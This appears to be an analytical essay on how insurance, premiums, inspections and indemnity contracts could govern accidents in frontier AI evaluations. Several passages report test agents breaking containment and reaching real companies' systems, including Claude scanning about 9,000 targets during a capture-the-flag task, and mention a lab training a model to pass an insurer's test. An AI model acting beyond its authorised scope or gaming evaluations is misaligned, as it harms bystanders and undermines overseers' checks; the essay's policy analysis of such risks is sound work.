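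Trout and colleagues describe how insurers helped develop safer practices in American anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims records and used them to work out safer practices. Adopting those practices reduced premiums by 15–25%. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, but better monitoring equipment also spread during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement insurers caused.

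Another example is workplace injury. American states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, and insurers responded by sending inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. But a patient's death or a crushed hand is hard to overlook and usually leads to a claim, while a copied database can go unnoticed for months.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. He also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

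Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions. Much of the recent argument has been about cyber insurance, the type of insurance most similar to cover for evaluation accidents.

### What happened in cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have done little to reduce their customers' risk. The insurers relied on long questionnaires that often failed to show whether a company had set up its safeguards properly. Because they couldn't tell how careful a company was, they based most premiums on revenue or industry. A company that improved its security might therefore save almost nothing, like the lab with the flat premium. An insurer that wanted a more thorough assessment risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter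 questionnaire.

Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. After a break-in, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that some of these lawyers don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff uses the record in court. Trout accepts this criticism and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the insured company.

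This habit would be especially harmful at an AI lab. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's accidents comes from the company's search of its own transcripts. A lawyer whose job was to limit claims might well have advised the company to search less and publish nothing.

Trout thinks the rest of the criticism is becoming out of date. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive risk, because a company pays more as it does more business. That argument doesn't transfer well to evaluations, because a premium based on revenue rises when a lab sells more subscriptions but not when it runs twice as many hacking tests.

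Insurers were also late to require safeguards. Trout and colleagues concede that competition for customers weakened insurers' bargaining power. They suggest that demanding multi-factor authentication sooner might have limited the surge in ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

### What loss ratios measure

Trout relies partly on loss ratios, which divide an insurer's claims by its premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. The US cyber insurance industry's ratio was 32.4% in 2017, despite that year's NotPetya malware attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when staff working from home gave criminals new openings. Schwarcz and Wolff emphasise that insurers had not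 anticipated the ransomware claims and had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

Trout concludes from this record that insurers price cyber risk fairly well on average. The 2017 figure is weaker support than it looks, because many NotPetya claims were made on property policies and would not have appeared in the cyber ratio. A ratio below 40% also suggests, by Trout's own standard, that insurers were charging too much.

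A stable loss ratio doesn't show that anyone became safer. If claims double from $50 million to $100 million and the insurer doubles its premiums from $100 million to $200 million, the ratio stays at 50% while the harm doubles. Trout acknowledges that the industry's average loss ratio is weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer. Yet insurance would reward a lab for isolating its tests only if the lab's premium depended on its own precautions.

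### Prevention or better customers?

Figures from Germany seem to offer more direct evidence. Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance, reports that insured companies' losses from cyber incidents grew by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime nationwide grew by 250%. Insured losses therefore roughly halved relative to the national figure. Allianz Commercial attributes this to policyholders' awareness of the risk, the precautions they took (many of them conditions of cover), and insurers' advice and help.

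The two figures measure different things, though. For the national figure, Allianz Commercial cites Bitkom, a digital industry association that surveys companies. Bitkom's 2025 survey, which covered data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, put the annual cost at €289 billion (AFP, 2025). Because cyber policies often exclude trade secrets, a rise in espionage could raise the national figure but barely affect insurance claims. Policy limits could also hold down the insured figure.

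Companies that buy insurance may also have been more careful to begin with. Tresa Stephens, who runs Allianz Commercial's North American cyber business, says buyers "tend to be risk aware" and are more willing to invest in security. If careful companies had always been the ones to buy cover, that alone would explain why insured companies' losses were lower, but not why those losses grew more slowly. That would happen only if the careful companies improved faster than the rest, perhaps for reasons unrelated to insurance, or if the mix of customers changed.

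An insurer's average loss can fall sharply just because it changes which companies it covers. Suppose it covers ten careful companies that each lose €100,000 a year and ten careless ones that each lose €300,000. The average loss is €200,000. If the insurer drops the careless companies, its average halves to €100,000, about the same relative improvement as in the German figures. No company has become safer, and the twenty companies together still lose €4 million a year.

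The German market did change. *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, a survey of around 1,200 companies by the economic research institute ZEW, found that almost half had cyber insurance and that the share was growing. The new customers might be more careful than the old ones, or less careful. If the 70% figure refers to total losses, some of the increase reflects the larger number of policyholders, and the average policyholder did better than the figure suggests.

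Some of the insured companies' improvement may also have come from attacks shifting to other companies. Michael Daum, who heads cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says criminals are moving on to businesses with weaker protection. That would slow the growth of insured losses and speed up the growth of everyone else's. This problem should matter less for evaluations, because an agent that a lab properly contains can't reach bystanders.

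The German figures are also less relevant to labs because they concern companies protecting themselves, which had good reasons to do so whatever their insurer wanted. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. A lab whose agent breaks into someone else's network doesn't suffer most of the damage, so it may be less likely to follow an insurer's advice.

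Newer claims data have the same weakness. Coalition reported in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* that its average claim cost 19% less than the year before, although attacks had increased. At Allianz Commercial, the severity of claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025. Better security plausibly explains both declines, and some of it probably came from safeguards that insurers required. But both insurers were reporting on customers they had chosen, without comparing them to similar companies that had applied for cover and not received it.

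Researchers can separate the two effects in car insurance. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, which is selection, but those who signed up then became 30% safer. Frontier labs are too few for a similar comparison of insured and uninsured companies, but an insurer could compare the same lab's tests before and after inspections began. A large lab runs enough tests for that comparison to show whether unplanned internet connections had become rarer.

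## Could premiums show how safe a lab's tests are?

An insurer that inspects a lab can see test machines, transcripts and accident reports that the public never sees. If the premium reflected what the insurer found, investors, regulators and people at risk from an accident could learn something from it about how safe the lab's tests are. *Uncovering a Gatekeeper* (Griffith, 2005) made this argument about directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. In a market that worked well, badly governed companies would pay more, and investors could treat a high premium as a warning. But Griffith wrote that "the signal is not being sent" because US companies had no incentive to publish their premiums and regulators did not require it.

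A lab's premium would work as a warning only if the insurer priced evaluations separately, based that price on the lab's own precautions, and covered a large share of the possible loss. Outsiders would also have to be able to see the premium and compare it with what other labs pay. Labs' insurance today probably meets none of these conditions.

### What the premium would have to measure

Labs are likely to insure evaluations together with many other risks. OpenAI's reported policy, for example, covers emerging AI risks in general. If a lab paid $100 million for such a policy, evaluations might account for $6.4 million of it, the illustrative premium calculated earlier. If the tests became twice as dangerous, the total premium would rise by about 6%, and a single copyright ruling could change it by more.

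The premium also has to depend on what the lab does to prevent accidents. Trout accepts that insurers may have to base AI companies' premiums on things they can easily verify, such as a company's scale and the sector it serves. Such premiums can't show how carefully a lab runs its tests. Insurers may also know little about their customers' precautions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

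If a lab has a large retention, its premium doesn't reflect most accidents. An insurer that covers only losses above $50 million would pay none of the payroll company's $10 million loss, so the premium could be low even if the lab had such an accident every month. A lab that insures itself has no market premium.

Comparing two labs' premiums is hard when their limits, retentions and exclusions differ. A big lab can also bargain its price down, and an insurer might accept too low a price to win a famous customer. Prices across the market rise and fall for reasons unrelated to any customer's conduct. According to the *2025 Directors & Officers Trend Report*, plentiful capital had pushed D&O rates down since 2022, although securities class actions rose slightly in 2024 for the second year in a row. The lower premiums were therefore not a sign of better governance.

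American nuclear plants come closer to meeting this condition. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, only one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes their liability cover. The NRC also requires every large reactor to carry the maximum primary cover available. So if two plants pay different premiums, it can't be because one found a cheaper insurer or bought a smaller policy.

Compulsory publication might not be enough to make premiums informative. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers already file pricing formulas with state regulators. But *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007), which drew on interviews with 41 people in the US market, found no underwriter who started from the filed formula. One senior underwriter said his company kept its real formula private. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators collect figures on AI policies, possibly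 including premiums and loss ratios. Market-wide totals would help insurers, but an outsider couldn't separate out one lab's figures.

### Too few accidents to count

Even a public premium for evaluations alone would need to be based on a reliable accident rate. Anthropic's July review found three accidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The illustrative $6.4 million premium is proportional to the rate, so it could reasonably have been anywhere from $1.3 million to $19 million. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about the cost of an accident, which was a guess.

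When accident counts are this small, chance can easily rank two labs in the wrong order. If one lab averages three accidents a year and a safer one averages 1.5, the safer lab will still record at least as many as the other in about one year in three.

Actuaries deal with small samples by combining a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. The traditional rule gives full weight to a customer's record once it contains 1,082 claims. A lab with Anthropic's accident rate would need about 51 million runs to reach that number, roughly 360 times as many as the July review covered, and its models would change many times before then. A common extension of the rule gives a shorter record a weight equal to the square root of its share of 1,082. A record of three accidents gets a weight of about 5%, and the industry average gets the other 95%. If a lab started at the average and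 halved its accident rate, its premium would therefore fall by less than 3%, or about $170,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of isolating a single test in the payroll company example.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide. Anthropic's three accidents involved different models and different fictional scenarios, but all three followed the same misunderstanding with Irregular, and four of the six runs hit the same company. Running an exercise 1,000 times on a wrongly connected machine shows an insurer what models do on that machine, but very little about how often the lab connects machines wrongly.

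The table keeps the total cost of the accidents at $6 million and changes only what the insurer counts as one event. The central estimate of the premium is $6.4 million in every row.

| What counts as one event | Events | 95% interval for the expected number | Premium range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | $2.3 million to $13.9 million |
| Each organisation | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | $1.3 million to $19 million |
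| The shared misunderstanding | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | $0.2 million to $36 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since one conversation between Anthropic and Irregular might have prevented all three accidents. Its highest figure is more than 200 times its lowest.

Undetected accidents are a separate problem that more data would not solve. The organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and the July review missed the January intrusion. If one lab has ten accidents and finds two, while another has four and finds them all, an insurer that prices on known accidents will charge the second lab twice as much, although the first is two and a half times as dangerous. Data from millions more runs would make the insurer more confident in this wrong ranking, because each lab would still miss the same share of its accidents.

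### Can inspections replace claims data?

Nuclear insurers have also had few accidents to learn from, and their site inspections help fill the gap. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, the inspections are partly for "securing underwriting and rating information" and supplement those of the NRC and an industry monitoring body.

An inspector at a lab could start with the measures that Anthropic says could have prevented its accidents or made them less likely. These include checking every route to the internet before an evaluation, watching the logs as it runs, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Lapses in these routines should be far more common than accidents, and so easier to measure. If an inspector checked 5,000 test machines and found unplanned internet connections on 100 of them, the 95% interval for the true share would be about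 1.6% to 2.4%. The inspector would have to sample many different exercises, because machines copied from one template would share its faults.

An insurer could reward the lab for a clean inspection by taking 25% off the illustrative premium, cutting it from $6.4 million to $4.8 million a year. The $1.6 million saving would give the lab ample reason to check its connections. An outsider who saw only the two premiums would learn much less than the insurer about how careful the lab is. Both figures are well within the range that chance alone could explain, and the difference would be informative only if the outsider knew that the same insurer had used the same method for both.

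Inspectors also find only the problems they think to look for. Trout's review of past catastrophes concludes that insurers price recognised risks fairly well but unrecognised ones very badly. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, coped reasonably well with Covid-19, while property and cyber insurers had overlooked their exposure and lost heavily. An inspector would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but would have been less likely to catch the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. The inspector might still have asked why testing resumed after the earlier warnings.

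Nobody can yet say how well inspection scores would predict a lab's losses. *Incentivizing Cyber Security Investment in the Power Sector* tried something similar for electricity companies, which also have few recorded incidents. Its pricing model used the industry's performance data from 2013 to 2015 and distinguished between companies. That doesn't show that it ranked them correctly, which is hard to check because of the same lack of incident data that made the model necessary.

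### Pricing a lab on its own test results

Trout and colleagues want insurers to treat evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data". This makes sense for a business that buys an agent to answer customers' emails, but it becomes circular for a lab that wants to insure the evaluations themselves. To find out what a model does when containment fails, someone has to run it without the usual safeguards, which is the activity the policy covers. The lab can do this safely on a sealed network, but the score then measures the model and does not show whether the lab's other tests are sealed.

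The lab also controls much of the evidence. It decides which version of the model to test and when, and it would soon learn what score earns a discount. It could then train the model to behave well on that particular test. A premium based on such a score would mostly reflect the lab's assessment of itself, even though an insurer set it. If the lab published its scores, outsiders could read them directly and wouldn't need the premium.

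An insurer can refuse a claim if the lab hid a bad result when it applied for cover, but that threat does not encourage the lab to look for problems. The score would be more credible if a body such as METR ran the exercise, chose the model version itself, and kept the details from the lab until afterwards. The insurer would then give outsiders information they could not get from the lab.

### What D&O premiums revealed about governance

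D&O insurance offers the closest real test of whether a premium can show how well a company is governed. *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) used data from Canada, where companies had to disclose the details of their policies. It compared the premiums of 110 companies from 1993 and 1994 with nine features of governance, such as the share of directors from outside the company and how many of them had joined under the current chief executive. The comparison allowed for business risks such as size, profitability and past lawsuits.

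A company whose governance was one standard deviation below average (worse than about five in six companies) paid about 32% more than an otherwise similar company. This was partly because badly governed companies bought higher limits. With the limit held constant, the difference was about 23%.

Core weighted each feature in his governance score by how strongly it predicted premiums in the same 110 companies, which tends to exaggerate the link between the score and premiums. His check against executive pay is more persuasive. Companies whose premiums were high for their business risk also tended to pay their chief executives more than company size and performance would justify, which other research links to poor governance. Gillan and Panasian also studied Canadian companies in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, and found that those with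 higher premiums were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits.

Evidence from the American market is less encouraging. Underwriters told Baker and Griffith that they tried to price governance, and that they cared more about a company's culture and its executives' character than about formal rules. One recalled asking a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. He replied, "It was a small aquifer," and the underwriter concluded that he was a bad risk.

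To turn such impressions into a price, underwriters began with a formula based on the company's stock market value and usually its industry, then raised or lowered the result at their own discretion. One broker thought these judgements could move the price by 40% in either direction, whereas underwriters said that a published governance rating moved it by up to 15% or, at one insurer, 20%. The insurers' own actuaries doubted that underwriters applied the same factors consistently. A risky company might even get a low price if it applied at the end of the month to an underwriter who was short of a sales target.

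Baker and Griffith's later work was more pessimistic. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* reports that D&O insurers did not monitor their customers' governance. Baker and Griffith blamed this partly on managers, who buy the insurance for self-serving reasons. *Failed Governance* (2018), a commentary on their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, reads the book as showing that premiums do not vary with risk.

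Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The 2007 article drew on interviews from the end of a period of high prices, when insurers had the leverage to ask awkward questions, and one broker said that attention to governance was already fading. Core also studied a country with fewer of the weak lawsuits that can make American premiums hard to interpret. On balance, D&O premiums seem to contain some information about governance, enough to detect when a researcher averages over a hundred companies but too little to judge any one company by. Nobody could do that averaging for frontier labs, because there are fewer labs than variables in Core's analysis.

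A premium can also reflect a lab's past losses more than its current safety. Verstein argues in *Changing Guards* (2022) that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers ignore even terrible governance because they expect to recover their losses from the same customer in later years. He proposes requiring companies to change insurers periodically. If a lab's premium doubled after an accident, some of the increase might go to repay the insurer for that accident, even if the lab had since fixed its tests.

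### What happens when premiums are public

Griffith wanted US regulators to make companies publish their D&O insurer, premiums, limits and retentions. Canada's experience suggests that such a rule would leave large gaps. Core started with 246 companies but got usable figures for fewer than half, because 84 had no D&O insurance and others relied on a parent company's policy or did not fully disclose their premiums.

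New York provides evidence on the side effects of disclosure, because state law requires companies incorporated there to disclose their D&O premiums. *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (Donelson, Hopkins and Yust, 2018) compares these companies with companies from other states between 1998 and 2010. Higher premiums at New York companies were associated with more shareholder class actions later, and the association came entirely from cases that courts dismissed. A plaintiff's lawyer can infer from a high premium that the company has plenty of insurance and that the insurer considers it risky. Donelson and his colleagues estimate that nationwide disclosure would have added weak cases equal to 12–19% of all securities class actions in the period.

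Bystanders harmed by evaluation accidents have so far brought too few claims, so a rule that encouraged lawsuits might help them. But published premiums would attract lawyers to the labs with the most insurance, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most dangerous tests. And a company that hadn't detected an intrusion wouldn't learn from a published premium that it had a claim.

### Other signals

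A policy's other terms might reveal more than its price, if outsiders could see them. But a large retention would mean little to outsiders unless they knew which side asked for it. An insurer may insist on one because it expects frequent small accidents. A lab might choose one to save on premiums because it trusts its own tests, or because it is rich enough to afford the losses.

Exclusions are most informative when they differ between labs. A standard clause that an insurer puts in every policy reflects its worries about AI as a whole. But if an insurer inspected three labs and excluded evaluations at only one, the inspection there probably went badly. Refusing to insure a lab after an inspection would be a stronger warning. Even so, an insurer might turn away a careful lab because it already covers several others that use the same outside evaluator. Refusals may also be rare when insurance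 is cheap. One D&O underwriter complained to Baker and Griffith that, at such times, underwriters who asked hard questions were considered last for the business.

Catastrophe bonds would let investors put a price on the risk. Buyers of such a bond lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so its price depends partly on how likely they think the disaster is, and it can change daily as they learn more. But investors also demand a higher return for taking the risk. If a bond with a 1% annual chance of total loss paid five percentage points more than a safe investment, reading the 5% as the probability would overstate it fivefold. A bond for AI disasters would probably pay out only for losses far larger than those of 2026, so its price would be almost useless for judging everyday containment.

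Audit ratings look more promising, because an auditor can examine the tests directly. Trout and colleagues propose a rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on one that US insurers use for fire protection, and a system for accrediting outside auditors. A rating would not depend on the lab's retention, its bargaining power or the state of the insurance market, but it would depend on who pays the auditor, since a lab that can choose its own will be tempted to choose a lenient one. A single grade could also hide the most important detail. A regulator could ask each lab to publish the share of its test machines on which an independent auditor found an unplanned internet connection. Outsiders could then compare labs on that figure without knowing their premiums.

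## What can an indemnity for evaluations do?

An indemnity between a lab and an outside evaluator determines which of them pays for an evaluation accident. A bystander such as the payroll company benefits only if the indemnity adds someone who can pay when the evaluator can't, or if the contract gives the company its own claim.

### Moving a $20 million loss

Suppose an accident costs the payroll company $20 million. A jury finds the lab and the evaluator equally at fault, and the court awards the full loss. The lab can pay whatever it owes, but the evaluator has only $3 million. The table shows how much of the loss each party ends up bearing, in millions of dollars.

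| Liability rule | Indemnity | Lab | Evaluator | Payroll company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | None | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Several-only | Lab covers evaluator | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Several-only | Evaluator covers lab | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Joint | None | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint | Lab covers evaluator | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | Evaluator covers lab | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes the payroll company $10 million, but the evaluator can pay only $3 million. An indemnity from the lab covers the missing $7 million. An indemnity from the evaluator increases the shortfall, because the lab then has its own $10 million claim on the evaluator. If the lab and the payroll company split the evaluator's $3 million equally, each gets $1.5 million, and the payroll company's shortfall rises to $8.5 million.

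Under joint liability, the payroll company can collect everything from the lab, so it doesn't need an indemnity. The evaluator may promise to cover the lab's whole $20 million, but the promise is worth only $3 million, which the lab could have claimed anyway as part of the evaluator's share of the fault.

The indemnity also affects how careful each party is. Suppose a precaution costs $150,000 and cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point, which saves $200,000 on average. Under several-only liability with no indemnity, the precaution saves the lab $100,000 and the evaluator $30,000, so they would lose money on it even if they split the cost. If the lab indemnifies the evaluator, the lab saves the full $200,000 and has good reason to pay for the precaution.

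If the lab covers all losses, the evaluator has little reason to be careful except to protect its reputation. That matters for precautions the lab can't easily observe, such as checking whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one. The lab could make the evaluator pay the first $1 million of any loss. Cutting the chance of a loss that large by one percentage point would then save the evaluator $10,000 on average, enough to justify an hour's check.

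An indemnity from the evaluator to the lab weakens the lab's incentive to prevent small accidents. The lab would pay nothing for any loss of $3 million or less, even though it trained the model and chose to test it without the usual safeguards.

If an evaluator with $3 million is liable for $10 million, the lab's indemnity covers the $7 million gap only if the lab has to pay before the evaluator does. California's Civil Code distinguishes a promise to cover liability, which is due once the evaluator is liable, from a promise to cover losses, which is due only after the evaluator has paid them. A promise to cover losses wouldn't help this evaluator, which can't pay the $10 million first.

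Bankruptcy can cause a similar problem. If the evaluator also owes other creditors $10 million, it has $13 million (its own $3 million plus the lab's $10 million) to cover debts of $20 million. If all the creditors rank equally, the payroll company gets $6.5 million of the evaluator's $10 million share and loses the other $3.5 million. The lab can avoid this by paying the payroll company directly.

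### Which systems may the agent touch?

No contract between a frontier lab and a private evaluator appears to be public. In its account of its accidents, Anthropic did not mention who had agreed to pay for them. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this does not commit it to paying Irregular's legal bills. The closest published examples come from clinical trials and penetration testing, in which a client hires security specialists to break into its own systems.

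Breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime, so penetration testers need to know that their client can give permission. Under Pentest People's *Master Services Agreement* (2024), the client promises that it owns the network and may authorise the test. If that is untrue and an outsider makes a claim, the client indemnifies the tester. ITL's *Service Terms* (2022) contain almost the same promise. Pentest Limited's *Terms & Conditions* require the client to get consent from any company that hosts its systems, and to compensate the tester for outsiders' claims if it does not.

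A client can give permission only for what it controls. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired a security firm to test its judicial system, and two of the firm's employees were jailed after trying to get into a county courthouse. According to KrebsOnSecurity, prosecutors charged them with burglary and dropped the case about four months later. The men sued, and the defendants, including the county, agreed to pay them $600,000 (*Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, 2026).

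The comparison with evaluations fails because a penetration tester's target has an owner who agreed to the test. In an evaluation, the intended target is fictional and any company harmed has not agreed to the test, so a promise that the client owns the target would be useless. An evaluation agreement instead needs a promise that the test machines can reach only a list of approved addresses, each belonging to the evaluator or to someone who has consented. Whoever configures the connection is best placed to make that promise and should indemnify the other party if it is false.

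The list could also help victims work out who attacked them. NCC Group's *Example authorisation form* gives clients the internet addresses its testers will use and warns that activity from any other address is not part of the test. Such a list would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the agents used a Modal customer's application as their base.

The agreement should also define the test's scope for the model itself. Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag, and in one run it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

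If a test needs open internet access, as AISI's did, a named person should approve it again for each new model. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes similar clauses in health-care contracts, which require the parties to review or renegotiate an indemnity when the AI system changes materially.

### Monitoring and notification

When two organisations could each monitor a test, each may assume the other is doing it. Inspectors at the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, found this kind of mistake in clinical trials. Several research organisations had not properly checked a trial's insurance because they assumed the ethics committee had, when the committee had only confirmed that insurance existed (*Insurance Review in Phase 1 Clinical Trials*, 2025).

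An evaluation agreement should name one party to watch the logs during the test and authorize that party to stop a run. The non-profit Center for Internet Security's *Network and Web App Pen Testing Terms and Conditions* require the customer to have someone available throughout a test to restore any service that fails. For an evaluation, the equivalent would be an engineer on call who can cut the connection.

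A contract should set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for each party to tell the other about an incident. Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents three days after identifying them.

It should also leave both parties free to warn bystanders. Britain's standard contract for commercial drug trials, the *Model Clinical Trial Agreement*, restricts such warnings. A sponsor, usually a drug company, pays a hospital to run the trial. If the hospital suffers a breach of the trial's personal data, it must inform the sponsor promptly but may not tell the people affected without the sponsor's written approval. Copying this clause into an evaluation contract would be dangerous, because the lab could stop an evaluator from warning the payroll company.

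### Caps and gross negligence

Penetration testers limit their liability to clients. Pentest Limited caps its liability at twice its charges and Pentest People at five times a year's charges, while CIS accepts no liability beyond refunding work it did not do. If a lab placed one $500,000 order a year, the evaluator would owe the lab at most $1 million under Pentest Limited's terms, $2.5 million under Pentest People's, and a refund for work not done under CIS's.

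Such a cap normally binds only the lab, so the payroll company could still sue the evaluator for the full amount the evaluator owes. But if the lab pays the payroll company and then tries to recover the evaluator's share, the cap limits how much the lab can recover.

A cap can still leave the evaluator with a reason to be careful. The British drug-trial contract generally caps the hospital's liability to the sponsor at the trial fees, or at twice the contract's value for wilful breaches and some others, such as breaches of confidentiality. *Guidance on the use of Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA)* (2026) accepts that this may not cover the sponsor's loss, but says that the risk of having to pay gives the hospital an additional incentive to take precautions. A cap of $1 million would give the evaluator in the example the same incentive without bankrupting it.

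Under the drug-trial contract, the sponsor indemnifies the hospital against injury claims from participants, except to the extent that the hospital's negligence or failure to follow the trial plan caused the injury. The same exception would defeat the purpose of an evaluation indemnity. The evaluator owes $10 million because it was negligent, so the lab's indemnity would not cover that debt, and the payroll company would again lose $7 million under several-only liability. An exception for departures from the plan would be just as harmful if it included departures by the agent, since nearly every evaluation accident involves one.

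The lab's indemnity should expressly cover the evaluator's ordinary negligence, because many courts won't assume that it does. The lab could reasonably exclude gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. The parties should define it with examples, such as letting a run continue after an alert that the agent has reached a real company. Even when the evaluator was grossly negligent, the lab should pay the bystander first and recover the money from the evaluator afterwards. Otherwise the bystander would lose its protection in the cases where the evaluator behaved worst.

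### Who runs the defence, and with whose insurance?

Whoever pays a claim usually wants to control the defence. Under the drug-trial contract, the hospital must notify the sponsor, let it take over the case at the sponsor's expense, and admit nothing without the sponsor's consent. The sponsor must consult the hospital and may not settle without its approval, which can't be unreasonably withheld. The ban on admissions does not apply to proper accident reports or statements the law requires. An evaluation agreement should likewise exempt warnings to bystanders.

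Letting the lab control the evaluator's defense is more of a problem when the two blame each other, because the lab's lawyers then have a reason to increase the evaluator's share of the fault. A full indemnity removes most of this conflict, since the lab pays the whole loss however the jury divides the fault. If the indemnity has a cap or an exception for gross negligence, the evaluator needs its own lawyer.

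Each party should also have to prove that it has suitable insurance. A certificate is not enough, because the policy might exclude AI or liability for the policyholder's own tests. For each trial, the MHRA expects independent research sites to check the sponsor's policy for inappropriate exclusions, and to check again when an annual policy renews. Under the guidance on the drug-trial contract, sponsors also should not insure themselves unless they have a separate fund that would pay participants even if the sponsor went out of business. A rich lab could meet that standard by setting money aside in such a fund, but not by relying on its general balance sheet.

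The indemnity can create a gap in the lab's insurance. Liability policies often exclude debts that the policyholder owes only because it agreed to them in a contract. If the lab promises to pay the evaluator's $10 million half of the liability, its insurer may refuse to cover that amount, so the lab should get the insurer's agreement before signing.

### A promise that bystanders can enforce

An evaluation agreement could let outsiders enforce one of its clauses. Pentest Limited's contract doesn't allow this, and Pentest People's allows it only for resellers or agents that the company approves. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a clause if the contract expressly allows it. The contract can identify the outsider by description, such as any organisation whose systems an agent enters without consent during a test. US courts also let outsiders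 enforce some promises made for their benefit. The lab would have to publish the clause, because outsiders can't rely on it if they don't know it exists.

Clinical trials offer a model for what the lab might promise. The *Clinical Trial Compensation Guidelines* (2014) come from the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In early trials where volunteers can expect no medical benefit, the sponsoring company must make a legally binding promise to compensate injured volunteers, who don't have to prove negligence or a defective product. The guidelines recommend that the sponsor itself promise to pay and settle any dispute with the research site separately. In most later trials, the promise is not legally binding and covers only serious, lasting injuries.

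The lab could promise to pay a bystander's reasonable costs of investigation, repair and notification, whoever was at fault. In the example, the payroll company would then have a contractual claim and could avoid the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence. The lab would pay up to $20 million and then collect the evaluator's $1 million contribution.

The comparison with clinical trials is limited because trial volunteers sign consent forms, doctors monitor them, and the sponsor knows how many there are. The guidelines also cover only bodily injury. A lab doesn't know how many organisations an escaped agent might reach, so it would probably insist on a cap per accident. It would also have to tell bystanders about intrusions they hadn't noticed, because otherwise they wouldn't claim and the promise would cost the lab very little.

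Even if claimants did not have to prove fault, they could still have to argue about causation. Clyde & Co's *Product Liability* (2026) reports that British drug companies routinely follow the ABPI guidelines on no-fault compensation, so disputes centre on whether the trial caused the injury. After a break-in, a lab's transcripts could often show whether the evaluation caused the harm, so the indemnity should include access to the relevant records.

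### Public evaluators

Governments can usually afford to compensate a bystander, but they can't sign indemnities as freely as companies can. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a payroll company with a valid claim over an AISI test would have a solvent defendant. An indemnity from the lab to AISI would save taxpayers money but add little protection for the payroll company.

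A government indemnity is more useful when AISI hires a small contractor. DSIT has advertised for a partner in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, and has published a redacted contract with the testing company Gray Swan, *Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement*. If a contractor like this had only $3 million, a government indemnity could cover the same shortfall as the lab's indemnity.

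HM Treasury's *IFRS 17 additional scope guidance* calls it relatively common for British public bodies to indemnify suppliers against unlikely but severe risks that insurers won't cover, such as incidents at nuclear sites. The Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* describes two stages of approval, Treasury consent and notification to Parliament.

The *Departmental Minute* (2025) from NS&I, the state savings bank, explains that if a potential liability exceeds £300,000 and no specific law authorises it, the minister normally describes it to Parliament and waits 14 sitting days before taking it on, except in cases of special urgency. A $20 million indemnity would far exceed that threshold, and the wait could delay a test that has to finish before a model's release.

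The government can also charge for taking on the risk. UKGI, which advises on such liabilities, tells departments in its *CLCC guidance* (2023) to consider charging. A fee that rose with the danger of the test would work like a risk-based insurance premium.

US agencies face a stricter limit. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided, and an open-ended indemnity could cost any amount. An agency can more easily make a capped promise if it sets aside enough money to honour it. The Australian Department of Finance's *What is a Commonwealth indemnity & who can grant indemnities?* advises Australian agencies that an indemnity can be limited. Congress can also authorise larger promises, as it has for space launches.

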